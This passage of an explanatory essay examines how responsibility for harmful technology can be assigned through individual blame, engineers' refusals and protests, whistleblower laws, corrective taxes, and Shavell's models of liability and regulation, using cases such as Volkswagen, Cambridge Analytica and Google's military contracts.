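Thompson proposes using such duties to address the problem of many hands. After a failure, investigators should identify both individual mistakes and flaws in the organisation's design. The organisation should then name particular people to watch for similar flaws and to change its structure or recommend changes. If they neglect this duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it. Thompson admits that this involves still more people, but their duties are more precisely defined.

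Thompson thinks it is a mistake for an investigation to leave out individual responsibility. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately named no culprits. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of "bad actors" would have broken up the commission. The decision was understandable, but Thompson argues that it made the report less useful to future officials, who could not learn from it what their predecessors should have done differently.

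The overseers need to be independent and well informed, and these aims can conflict. People learn an organisation's secrets by working there and making friends, which also makes them less willing to criticise it. Volkswagen's plea agreement dealt with this by requiring an outside monitor for three years. The monitor had to know environmental and anti-fraud law and understand the car industry or a similar one. Volkswagen proposed the candidates, but the Justice Department chose the monitor, and the company promised not to hire that person for at least two years afterwards.

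If an overseer can only recommend changes, the company can ignore the advice and then blame the overseer when something goes wrong, which would create another moral crumple zone. A person responsible for keeping a dangerous AI model isolated during a test should therefore have the power to stop the test.

### Does sharing responsibility reduce it?

Many people conclude that institutions bear most of the responsibility for harmful technology. Even Thompson, who wants to hold individuals responsible wherever possible, accepts that a large organisation can do more damage than its members could reasonably answer for. The diesel scandal has cost Volkswagen about €33 billion, which its engineers could never have paid. The company could also change how it approved engines, which an engineer in prison could not do. Cooper and colleagues want permanent institutions that can demand explanations, and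 in some cases compensation, without proof of which employee was at fault.

Others reply that sharing responsibility with others doesn't reduce a person's own. If two people push a stranger's car off a cliff, and neither could have moved it alone, each is to blame for destroying the whole car. The Braunschweig court reasoned similarly, treating each defendant as part of a joint fraud from the time he learned of the software rather than dividing the guilt among those involved.

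These conclusions are compatible because compensation can be divided among the people responsible in a way that blame can't. If 100 people had to repay the €2.1 billion of damage equally, each would owe €21 million. If another 100 people had joined the fraud, each would owe half as much, but Hadler would not have been half as guilty.

Blame is easier to assign in the Volkswagen case, because the software was illegal and the people who approved it knew it was meant to cheat. The Facebook engineers who built the tools for sharing friends' data were following an open company policy, and may have thought it harmless. Whether they deserve blame depends on whether they should have foreseen what someone like Kogan would do with the data. The executives who set the policy had more power to change it and more reason to ask how the data might be used.

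## What happens when engineers refuse, protest or report

An engineer who refuses to build a harmful system protects people only if the company then drops, delays or changes it. Nobody knows how often that happens, because companies rarely explain why they cancel projects. The evidence comes mostly from engineers' own accounts, a few public protests and the histories of famous whistleblowers.

### What engineers did about their concerns

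Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It’s about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they had to work on. They advertised the survey on Twitter, on programming forums and at a developers' meetup. Between May and August 2022, 115 people answered, and 21 of them gave interviews. Seventeen people were worried about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance.

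These counts don't show how common each concern is, because the respondents chose themselves and most had a story to tell. The survey is more useful for what happened next, which depended heavily on how much of the business the concern called into question. Widder and colleagues distinguish four scopes:

| Scope of the concern | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A suspected error in safety simulations for construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data-entry mistake |
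| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, and the engineer resigned |
| A whole product | Telecoms software that the engineer suspected was helping government surveillance | The engineer felt powerless to stop it and worked less |
| The whole business | Payday lending | The engineer thought it was futile to object |

The crane company wanted accurate simulations anyway, but the payday lender's founders would have had to close their company. This pattern fits Vardi's premise that companies won't give up a profitable, legal business for ethical reasons, although the pattern is based on a few interviews.

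Even small requests could fail. One engineer had to build an app that tracked employees' locations, and suggested switching the tracking off whenever they left the work site. His manager agreed that the company shouldn't monitor people's comings and goings, but rejected the change as too much work.

Engineers sometimes had more success with a business argument. A researcher who feared that a face-recognition project would help surveillance pointed out that his team was too small to build a system that could identify anyone in a picture. Managers let him build an easier one that only checked whether two pictures showed the same person. This tactic works when the less harmful product is also cheaper to build, so it does little to stop a harmful product that makes money.

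Some engineers refused openly. One thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients. He told his manager to discipline or fire him because he wasn't going to do it, and management reconsidered. Others resisted quietly, including one who deliberately did a bad job on a system for getting past spam filters. A few moved to other projects, which ended their involvement but left the work to their colleagues.

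Resignations had mixed results. One respondent said the company hired someone else, and wished he had taken the contract and done it badly. But a contractor heard that his client had cancelled a project after he quit. So the excuse that someone else will do the work is sometimes false, especially when a project is struggling and few people understand it.

Whether people could act often depended on their finances. One interviewee had received a life insurance payment after his father's death and no longer needed the salary. Migrants had less freedom, because an engineer on an American H-1B work visa usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. One interviewee said people in that position take whatever work is available. Another interviewee raised a concern at an aid organisation, and a director told him that his career in the sector was more or less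 over.

### How many engineers would comply

Surveys that don't seek out worried engineers give a better idea of how common these situations are, though none is representative. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 software workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of the 181 who answered the question, 68 (38%) said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical.

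Engineers appear less powerless in the same survey than in Widder's interviews. Among people who saw ethical problems in their employer's software, only 30 of 121 said they could rarely or never intervene, and 31 of 116 said that sharing their views with senior colleagues rarely or never influenced the product. One likely reason for the difference is that Olson and colleagues also counted problems such as poor access for disabled users, which a company can fix without changing how it makes money.

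*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) reports more pessimistic results from a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Asked about building something that restricted people's freedoms, 74% said they would still do it, while 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported that most engineers "confess they would turn a blind eye".

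The question doesn't support that reading. It was a hypothetical about what developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties", and its example, a security feature that "could be used to surveil citizens", could describe an ordinary security camera or a login record. Some of the 74% may also have meant that they would object first and then build the feature, since Miklian and Hoelscher mention a separate answer about complying "without significant objection". They did not publish the full questionnaire, so readers can't check the answer choices.

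The 26% is also hard to interpret because it combines people who would refuse with people who would only raise the matter with someone senior. Asking a manager about a feature is much less risky than refusing to build it. The finding about regret concerns real projects, but it doesn't show how serious the harm was or whether the developers foresaw it.

### From Project Maven to the sit-ins over Nimbus

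Engineers have more leverage when they act together, because a company can replace one person more easily than a whole team. The best-known success was at Google, which in 2017 began helping the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter of protest in 2018, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and then published a promise not to build AI for weapons.

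The employees' protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir, a data-analysis company.

Google was much less accommodating over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and California. The company fired 28 people the next day and about 50 in all, according to the protesters. Google said they had disrupted their colleagues' work, and it kept the contract.

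The tactics partly explain the different responses, since signing a letter disrupts an office less than occupying it. The money may explain more. Suppose that each employee who leaves costs the company $200,000 to replace. Google told its staff that Maven was worth only $9 million, so 45 departures would have cancelled out the revenue:

$9,000,000 ÷ $200,000 = 45.

If Google's share of Nimbus is half, or $600 million, 3,000 employees would have to leave. These figures are rough, because revenue isn't profit and Google's managers had hoped Maven would lead to much larger contracts. But they suggest why a protest that stops a small contract may not stop a large one.

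### Protests in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's response in 2025 was more mixed. It fired employees who interrupted its 50th-anniversary event in April to protest against its work for the Israeli military. It also fired others who joined protests at its headquarters in August, including an occupation of its president's office. In September it cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

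Microsoft already had rules against using its products for mass surveillance of civilians, and it credited the Guardian's reporting for its decision. The protests had gone on for more than a year before that, so the new evidence probably mattered more than the pressure from staff. Employees may still have made the company act on the evidence sooner.

Google's military work grew in 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google was one of eight companies whose agreements to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks were announced on 1 May. With so many suppliers, one company's withdrawal would probably do little to stop the Pentagon from using AI.

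Several employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, resigned or prepared to leave over military work, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). One was Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). She stopped working the day after Google announced its classified contract in April, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Her departure took an engineer off a project she thought useful, while the contract she opposed went ahead. It may have persuaded some colleagues, but it put little direct pressure on the military work.

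Workers' bargaining power had also weakened since Maven. In 2018 technology companies were hiring quickly, and an engineer who left Google could expect other offers. By 2026 many engineers were more worried about keeping their jobs. ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) describes a rally at Google's headquarters in July, after Meta had sent layoff notices to 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. The petition had more signatures than the Maven letter, but Google's workforce had more than doubled, and employees who are asking for job security cannot easily threaten to quit.

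The best AI researchers are still scarce, so the change affects them much less than others. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered several of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A researcher offered that much could afford to refuse almost anything, though the money is also a strong reason to stay quiet.

DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union to make their influence more durable. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), two unions applied on 12 November to the government body that can order a vote. About 1,000 employees would qualify. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had listened to both supporters and opponents and acted in good faith.

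Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of employees at 1,200 and reports that organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology for automated killing or surveillance. The vote on union recognition had not taken place by the start of December. Winning it would not guarantee that right, because British law requires employers to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays with a union recognised through such a vote. Google could refuse to discuss anything else.

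British law has also become more helpful to organisers. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that a new law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its offices. In the United States, labour law mainly protects workers who act together over their own pay and conditions, so an engineer fired for protesting about a customer has a weaker case.

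### How whistleblower protection works

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing to someone who can act on it, such as a regulator. Most whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish whistleblowers and let those who are punished sue. Some also provide for a reward. Reports can make other regulation work better by raising the chance of a penalty, because an insider may know about a violation that an inspector would never find.

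California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier AI developers who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Companies may not punish them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

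SB 53 protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across the same danger may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees if they report that the company has broken the law. SB 53 also covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, and not reports to journalists or to outside evaluators like the one that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

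The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a much wider range of workers than SB 53 does, and they can go straight to a public authority. They can usually go to the press only if earlier reports got no proper response or the danger is imminent. Neither the directive nor SB 53 offers a reward.

### What rewards would have to cover

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, pays successful whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Beri and Baker (2026) report in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* that the programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. They recommend a similar programme for AI, perhaps with a higher percentage.

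Suppose that reporting would cost an engineer C in lost earnings. The report has a chance a of leading to a penalty of S, and the engineer would receive a share r. Reporting pays on average only if

a × r × S > C.

If reporting would lose an engineer $3 million and offer a 10% chance of receiving 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million for the engineer to come out ahead on average. California's SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so even a guaranteed 30% share would be at most $300,000. Adding rewards to the law would therefore do little for well-paid engineers unless the fines also rose.

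Rewards have drawbacks too. They encourage people to send worthless tips, and the SEC received 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year but paid only 47 people. Beri and Baker reply that false tips do little damage as long as they don't lead to penalties, but officials need enough staff to sort through them. The reward also has to be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise a company and an employee could arrange a violation together and split what was left of the reward after paying the penalty. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether offering money weakens people's moral reasons for reporting.

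### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker chose 30 cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases spanned 15 industries and ran from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, often mixed with others, while money was a factor for 27%. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so these figures don't show that rewards are ineffective.

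Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers, and 43% to 57% suffered damage to their careers. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Four people received death threats. But reporting helped the careers of 17% to 30% of them, including Erin Brockovich, who exposed water pollution by a Californian utility and later made a career of campaigning for clean water.

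Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to someone outside it. This suggests many found internal channels inadequate, although people whose managers fixed the problem straight away would seldom appear on a list of famous whistleblowers.

The sample is also biased because it includes only successful reports, and retaliation may have made some of the cases famous. The true rate of retaliation among all whistleblowers could therefore be lower. Even a random sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points around a figure of 60%. The study is good evidence that retaliation is a serious risk, but it doesn't show precisely how large that risk is.

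Beri and Baker recommend anonymous reporting, a ban on retaliation and an office that advises people before they report. They also recommend special American visas for whistleblowers from other countries. These could help some of the migrants whom Widder and colleagues describe, if the visas let them stay after losing their jobs.

### When the harm is legal

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that someone has broken a rule. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter pointing out that this leaves a large gap, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to let employees raise such risks publicly if internal channels failed.

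SB 53 fills part of the gap by protecting employees who report a danger even if it isn't illegal. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, on the scale of dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. Widder's respondents most often raised concerns about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance, which would rarely meet that standard.

British law is broader. It protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law, provided the report is in the public interest. It also cancels any part of a contract that would prevent a protected report. An engineer worried about a lawful advertising system would still have no protection. Speaking to the press is also much riskier than speaking to a regulator.

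DeepMind staff object to legally binding limits on what they can say in public, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that the limits may still apply after employees leave. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but preventing former employees from describing lawful harms also keeps them from helping voters decide whether to outlaw those harms.

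The Cambridge Analytica case shows how much can depend on someone willing to risk legal liability. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told journalists about the harvest of Facebook profiles in 2018. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes him as one of the few technology whistleblowers who had risked liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, and credits him with setting off a series of federal inquiries. American law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, and this protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper.

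A Facebook engineer could have reported in 2014 that the company seemed to be breaking its FTC order by misleading users. An engineer who objected only to sharing friends' data with developers would have found it much harder to make a report, because the sharing was open company policy. Offering a reward would not have helped, because the reward is a percentage of the penalty, and there is no penalty without a violation.

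## How taxes and liability put a price on harm

A company that causes harm without breaking the law can't be fined, and its employees have no violation to report. Taxes and some kinds of liability can still apply, because neither has to depend on a broken rule. Either could make the harm expensive enough for the company to stop.

### Why harm can persist

The argument for changing incentives has four steps:

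1. Companies usually choose whatever earns them the most.
2. Some of the costs of data-driven systems are externalities, so other people bear them.
3. Companies therefore do more harm than they would if they had to pay for it.
4. A company that had to pay for all the harm it did would stop whenever the harm was greater than its gain.

Vardi claims that companies won't give up a profitable, legal business, but the argument only requires that they usually won't. Its second step, however, is true only of some harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers who notice that a chatbot invents facts can switch to another one, so AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to fix the problem. Outsiders can't put the same pressure on a company, because they never bought its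 product.

Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, also trace the harms of AI to large companies' need for profit and growth, but they don't expect technical fixes or regulation to be enough. They argue that these companies are rich enough to escape regulation, and want researchers to refuse corporate funding and form unions. Their review doesn't measure how much of the harm the profit motive explains, and public agencies also use harmful systems without expecting a profit. But their argument about corporate power applies to taxes too, since companies can also lobby against those.

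### How a careful company can lose

Suppose that two companies share a market worth $20 million a year. A careful company spends $2 million on safety tests and launches its product later. If both companies are careful, or both are careless, they split the market equally. If only one is careful, its rival launches first and takes $15 million. This table shows their yearly profits:

| | B is careful | B is careless |
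|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A earns $8 million, B earns $8 million | A earns $3 million, B earns $15 million |
| A is careless | A earns $15 million, B earns $3 million | A earns $10 million, B earns $10 million |

Whatever B does, A earns $7 million more by being careless, and the same is true for B. A company that stays careful on principle may earn $3 million while its rival earns $15 million, and its investors may not accept that for long.

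Now suppose that each careless company does $9 million of harm to outsiders. Two careless companies earn $20 million between them but do $18 million of harm, for a net gain of $2 million. Two careful companies would produce a net gain of $16 million. If a careless company had to pay for the harm it did, it would earn $6 million against a careful rival and $1 million against a careless one. A careful company would earn $8 million and $3 million in the same two cases, so both companies would switch to being careful. Any charge above $7 million would have this effect.

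Without a charge, these companies have no reason to agree to be careful, because they earn more when both are careless. That changes if carelessness damages the industry's reputation. If each careless company cost itself and its rival $3 million each in lost trust, they would earn $4 million each if both were careless and $8 million each if both were careful. But either could still make $12 million by breaking an agreement to be careful while its rival kept it.

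Trout thinks the AI industry has a problem of this kind with catastrophic risks. A start-up that is losing money fears falling behind more than it fears a rare disaster, so it spends too little on research that might prevent one. The evidence for this is only suggestive. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that is an opinion about what companies should do. Trout also acknowledges that studies of pollution have mixed results on whether competition makes companies less careful.

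### Corrective taxes

A corrective tax charges a company an amount equal to the harm it does to others. Suppose a new feature earns a company $10 per user and costs other people $14 per user. The company will launch it, even though society as a whole loses $4 per user. If the company has to pay a tax of $14 per user, it would lose $4 per user by launching the feature, so it won't.

The tax works only if officials can measure most of the harm. If they find only half of it, they will set the tax at $7, and the company will keep the feature and make $3 per user. Here, they have to find more than 71% of the harm (10 ÷ 14) before the company has a reason to drop the feature. Overestimating the harm can end a feature that is worth keeping. One that earned $20 and did $14 of harm would be worth keeping by this measure, but a $28 tax would end it.

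A corrective tax can work even when officials don't know how to make a product safer. If a company can spend $3 per user on a redesign that cuts the harm from $14 to $4, its tax falls by $10 per user, so it has a reason to look for that redesign. But this works only if the tax falls when the harm does. A flat charge of a dollar per profile might have ended Cambridge Analytica's project, but it would also have charged a medical researcher the same amount, and it would have given neither of them any reason to store the data safely.

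Officials have to set a tax before they know how much harm will follow, so they can get it wrong, just as they can with a rule. Courts have an advantage because they award damages after the event. That advantage is smaller for personal data, since even years later nobody could say what most of the app users' friends in the Cambridge Analytica case had lost.

A tax on expected harm also has an advantage over damages, because a company doesn't need to be rich to pay it. If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, the expected harm is $1 million a year. Many start-ups could pay that, but very few could pay $10 billion after an accident. However, somebody has to estimate the probability of an accident to set the tax, which is difficult.

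### One person's data reveals facts about others

Personal data is especially hard to price because it is seldom about only one person. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which platforms buy users' data and use it to infer things about other users. In this model, data prices end up too low and people share too much.

An example in *Data Trading with a Monopoly Social Network* (2020) shows how one person's sale of data can harm another. Two users, whom we can call Ann and Ben, have closely related data. Suppose that information about either of them is worth $1 to a platform, while Ann values her privacy at 50 cents and Ben values his at $3. If their data were unrelated, Ann would sell and Ben would refuse. But because it is related, once Ann sells, the platform can infer almost everything it wants to know about Ben. He has little privacy left to protect,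 so he will sell for almost nothing. His data also reveals Ann's, so she can't charge much either. The platform gains about $2, while Ann and Ben lose about $3.50 in privacy and receive very little in return.

In this example Ben sells his data cheaply even though he values his privacy at three times what the platform would pay. Users may therefore value their privacy even when their data sells for little, though people often treat the low price as proof that they don't. The example is also a problem for Lessig's proposal to give people a property right in their data, because Ben could own his data and still lose his privacy.

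In theoretical work, Acemoglu and colleagues found that competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off overall if the data market closed. They also propose a less drastic scheme, in which users share their data through a mediator. Whether a real market meets the conditions for closure depends on how much its users value privacy, which is hard to measure.

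Refusing to share data protects people even less when there are many others like them. *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines a data externality as the effect on one consumer of other consumers' decisions to share. When a large group has the same tastes as you, a company learns almost as much without your data as with it. The effect is harmful if the company only learns how much to charge you, but it can be beneficial if you also learn something, as drivers do when a navigation app uses other people's locations to warn them about traffic.

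Even when companies use data only to set prices, some people gain. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a shop that passes customer records to an insurer. Some people would pay $3 for a policy and the rest only $1, but the insurer can't tell them apart. It earns more by charging $3 if more than a third of them would pay that much, and by charging $1 otherwise. If the insurer thinks the share is 30%, it charges $1. If the shop's records raise its estimate to 40%, the price rises to $3 for similar people who may never have visited the shop. If the records instead lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, the price would fall to $1, and other people would save $2 or be able to afford a policy for the first time.

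A tax on all data sharing would therefore discourage some sharing that helps people. Sun finds that letting each customer veto the use of other people's records in setting her own price would be better. In the model, this works better than either a ban or unrestricted sharing, because customers refuse only when the records would hurt them. A veto would be much harder to put into practice, since customers would have to know which records an insurer was using and how those records affected the price.

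### Shavell's model of liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, asked when it is better to make companies pay for accidents afterwards and when it is better to set a safety standard in advance. Suppose that a company spends x on care, that its chance of causing an accident is p(x), and that an accident would do harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

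x + p(x)h,

which is the cost of care plus the expected harm. The company should keep spending until another dollar of care prevents only a dollar of expected harm.

In Shavell's numerical example, p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each additional $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%. The ideal amount of care is then

10 × ln(0.1h).

The harm a company could do is equally likely to be any multiple of $1,000 from $10,000 to $100,000, so the least dangerous company should spend $69.08 on care and the most dangerous $92.10.

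Each company knows its own h. It would choose the ideal level of care if it always had to pay for the harm in full, but its victims might not sue, and it might not have enough money. If q is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and y is the value of the company's assets, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. A company with $60,000 that could do $100,000 of harm, and that has a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit, will be only as careful as if the harm were $30,000.

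The regulator can make every company meet a standard, but it doesn't know how dangerous each one is, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. The best it can do is require $86.12 of care, the amount that suits the average company, which could do $55,000 of harm. Safer companies then spend too much and more dangerous ones too little.

The table compares the results, using Shavell's formula. The last column is the cost of care plus expected harm, averaged over all companies.

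| | Care if h is $10,000 | Care if h is $55,000 | Care if h is $100,000 | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal care | $69.08 | $86.12 | $92.10 | $94.6 |
| One standard for all | $86.12 | $86.12 | $86.12 | $96.1 |
| Liability, with y = $80,000 and q = 90% | $68.02 | $85.07 | $88.82 | $94.7 |
| Liability, with y = $60,000 and q = 50% | $62.15 | $79.19 | $80.06 | $99.4 |

Liability comes very close to the ideal when companies have $80,000 and victims sue 90% of the time. Regulation does better than liability when companies have $60,000 and victims sue half the time. The totals look similar partly because careless companies save money on care, but the difference in harm is larger. With ideal care, every company's expected harm is $10. Under the weaker liability, it is $20 for most companies and $33 for the most dangerous.

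A government can also combine a safety standard with liability. Each company then takes as much care as the standard requires, or more if the threat of a lawsuit makes that worthwhile. Shavell finds that when companies have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, it is best to use both, with a standard that requires spending only $70 on care. The standard can be low because liability already makes most companies spend more than that, so it affects only those that could do less than about $13,000 of harm.

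Adding the standard in that case saves only about a tenth of a cent per company. With assets of $70,000 and a 65% chance of a lawsuit, the best standard is $76, and adding it to liability saves about 13 cents per company. With assets of $60,000 and a 50% chance of a lawsuit, liability is too weak to add anything to the $86.12 standard. In Shavell's model, using both remedies is therefore better than using one in many cases, but the gain from the second may be small.

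### What the model leaves out or adds later

Regulators sometimes know about dangers that companies don't. Shavell adds a second source of harm to the model, which only the regulator can measure and which might be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Companies assume it is $10,000 on average. If it is $20,000, they take too little care, and the best standard to combine with liability rises from $70 to $81. If it is zero, companies are already careful enough and it is best to set no standard. AI developers may be in a similar position, because a regulator that receives incident reports from all of them could spot a danger that looks like a fluke to each one.

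Liability has an advantage in administrative costs because courts get involved only after an accident, while inspectors have to check companies that never have one. In Shavell's example, the average chance of an accident is about 0.0003, so if each accident leads to $200 in legal costs, the average is 6 cents per company. But liability is expensive when accidents do happen. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) reports estimates that the system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive.

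The model assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Courts more often apply the negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took too little care. This rule can give a company a stronger reason to be careful, since it owes nothing if it takes enough care. But courts have to decide how much care is enough, which is hard for AI while developers disagree about good practice. The rule also does nothing to limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes. A company that guards its data properly would owe nothing if thieves stole it, so it has little reason to collect less.

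### Companies that can't pay

The threat of a larger award has no effect on a company that is already judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages it would owe. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, partly because it could never lose more than $100 million.

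Such people also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that the victims would otherwise have borne.

Pollution provides good evidence that companies respond to these limits. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. Some regional courts had already taken this view, so the ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compares plants in the more and less affected areas. Over the next five years, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants did not produce noticeably more, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution.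 The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as Shavell's theory predicts.

One solution is to make insurance compulsory, so that a company pays for the risk in advance through its premiums. Texas did this for oil and gas drillers in 2001. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small drillers' environmental record improved substantially. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), small drillers broke water-protection rules less often after the change, while the record of large ones, which could already pay for their accidents, did not change meaningfully. Part of the improvement came because small drillers produced less, and those with the worst records left the business. Their exit is what should happen if some of them were profitable only because they couldn't pay for the damage.

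Insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't observe the company's precautions. Shavell points out that an insurer can easily check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but may struggle to tell how well it trains its operators. If the premium doesn't depend on the training, a company with full cover has less reason to pay for it. Much of what makes an AI system safe is similarly hard for an insurer to check.

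Companies can also move a risk to someone who can't pay. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. An AI company could similarly put a dangerous product in a small subsidiary. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that if the law treated AI systems as persons that could be sued, victims might win their cases against defendants that own nothing, while the companies that profited from the systems escaped liability.

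### Privacy, biased decisions and AI catastrophes

For privacy, the main problem is that q is low. Someone whose data leaks may never find out, may be unable to trace the leak, or may have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. In theory, courts can correct for this by awarding damages of h ÷ q instead of h. If a leak does $50 million of harm and the company has a 10% chance of having to pay, damages of $500 million give it the right incentive.

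But multiplying damages makes it more likely that the company can't pay. If the chance of having to pay is 1%, damages for the same leak should be $5 billion, which Facebook could pay and most companies couldn't. However high the award, the most a company can expect to lose is its assets multiplied by its chance of having to pay. A company with $100 million and a 1% chance of having to pay will therefore never treat a leak as costing it more than $1 million. In Shavell's model, regulation or a tax on collecting data would work better for companies like this, although either would still require a reasonable estimate of the harm.

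Biased decisions are also hard for victims to detect. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, while an auditor can compare thousands of decisions. The public authority may therefore know more about the harm than the people who suffer it, which is an argument for regulation. But the harm also depends on how each employer uses the tool, which the employer knows better than any official. In such cases, the model implies that the best policy is a modest standard for everyone, with liability to make the riskiest users do more.

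Some sellers of automated decisions have little money and are hard to sue. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes start-ups that sell legal help from AI to people who can't afford a lawyer. Many of these companies are short of money and use contracts that limit their liability. A customer who loses a home because of bad advice would need a lawyer to sue, but customers use these services because they don't have one.

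Victims of a catastrophic AI accident would have every reason to sue, but the harm could far exceed what the company responsible could pay. Trout asked which AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups could not, and in 2025 it was uncertain whether OpenAI or Anthropic could raise the money. That part of the analysis has dated quickly, since Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion and investors have since valued the company far more highly.

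Richer companies have more to lose, but none could pay for the damage in the worst cases. A company with $100 billion that might do $1 trillion of damage would still ignore nine-tenths of that damage. If an accident killed most people, there might be no court left to hear the case, so q would also be close to zero.

Several proposals aim to make liability work better before that point. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt AI company can't. This would compensate victims and give each company a reason to watch its rivals, though careful companies would pay for careless ones. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to increase punitive damages after a near miss. Suppose an accident does $10 million of harm, and one in 1,000 such accidents would turn into a $100 billion catastrophe. The company would owe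 the $10 million plus another $100 million for the risk it took. This would collect the money while the company still existed. But a court would have to estimate the odds of a catastrophe, and nobody has the data to do that for AI.

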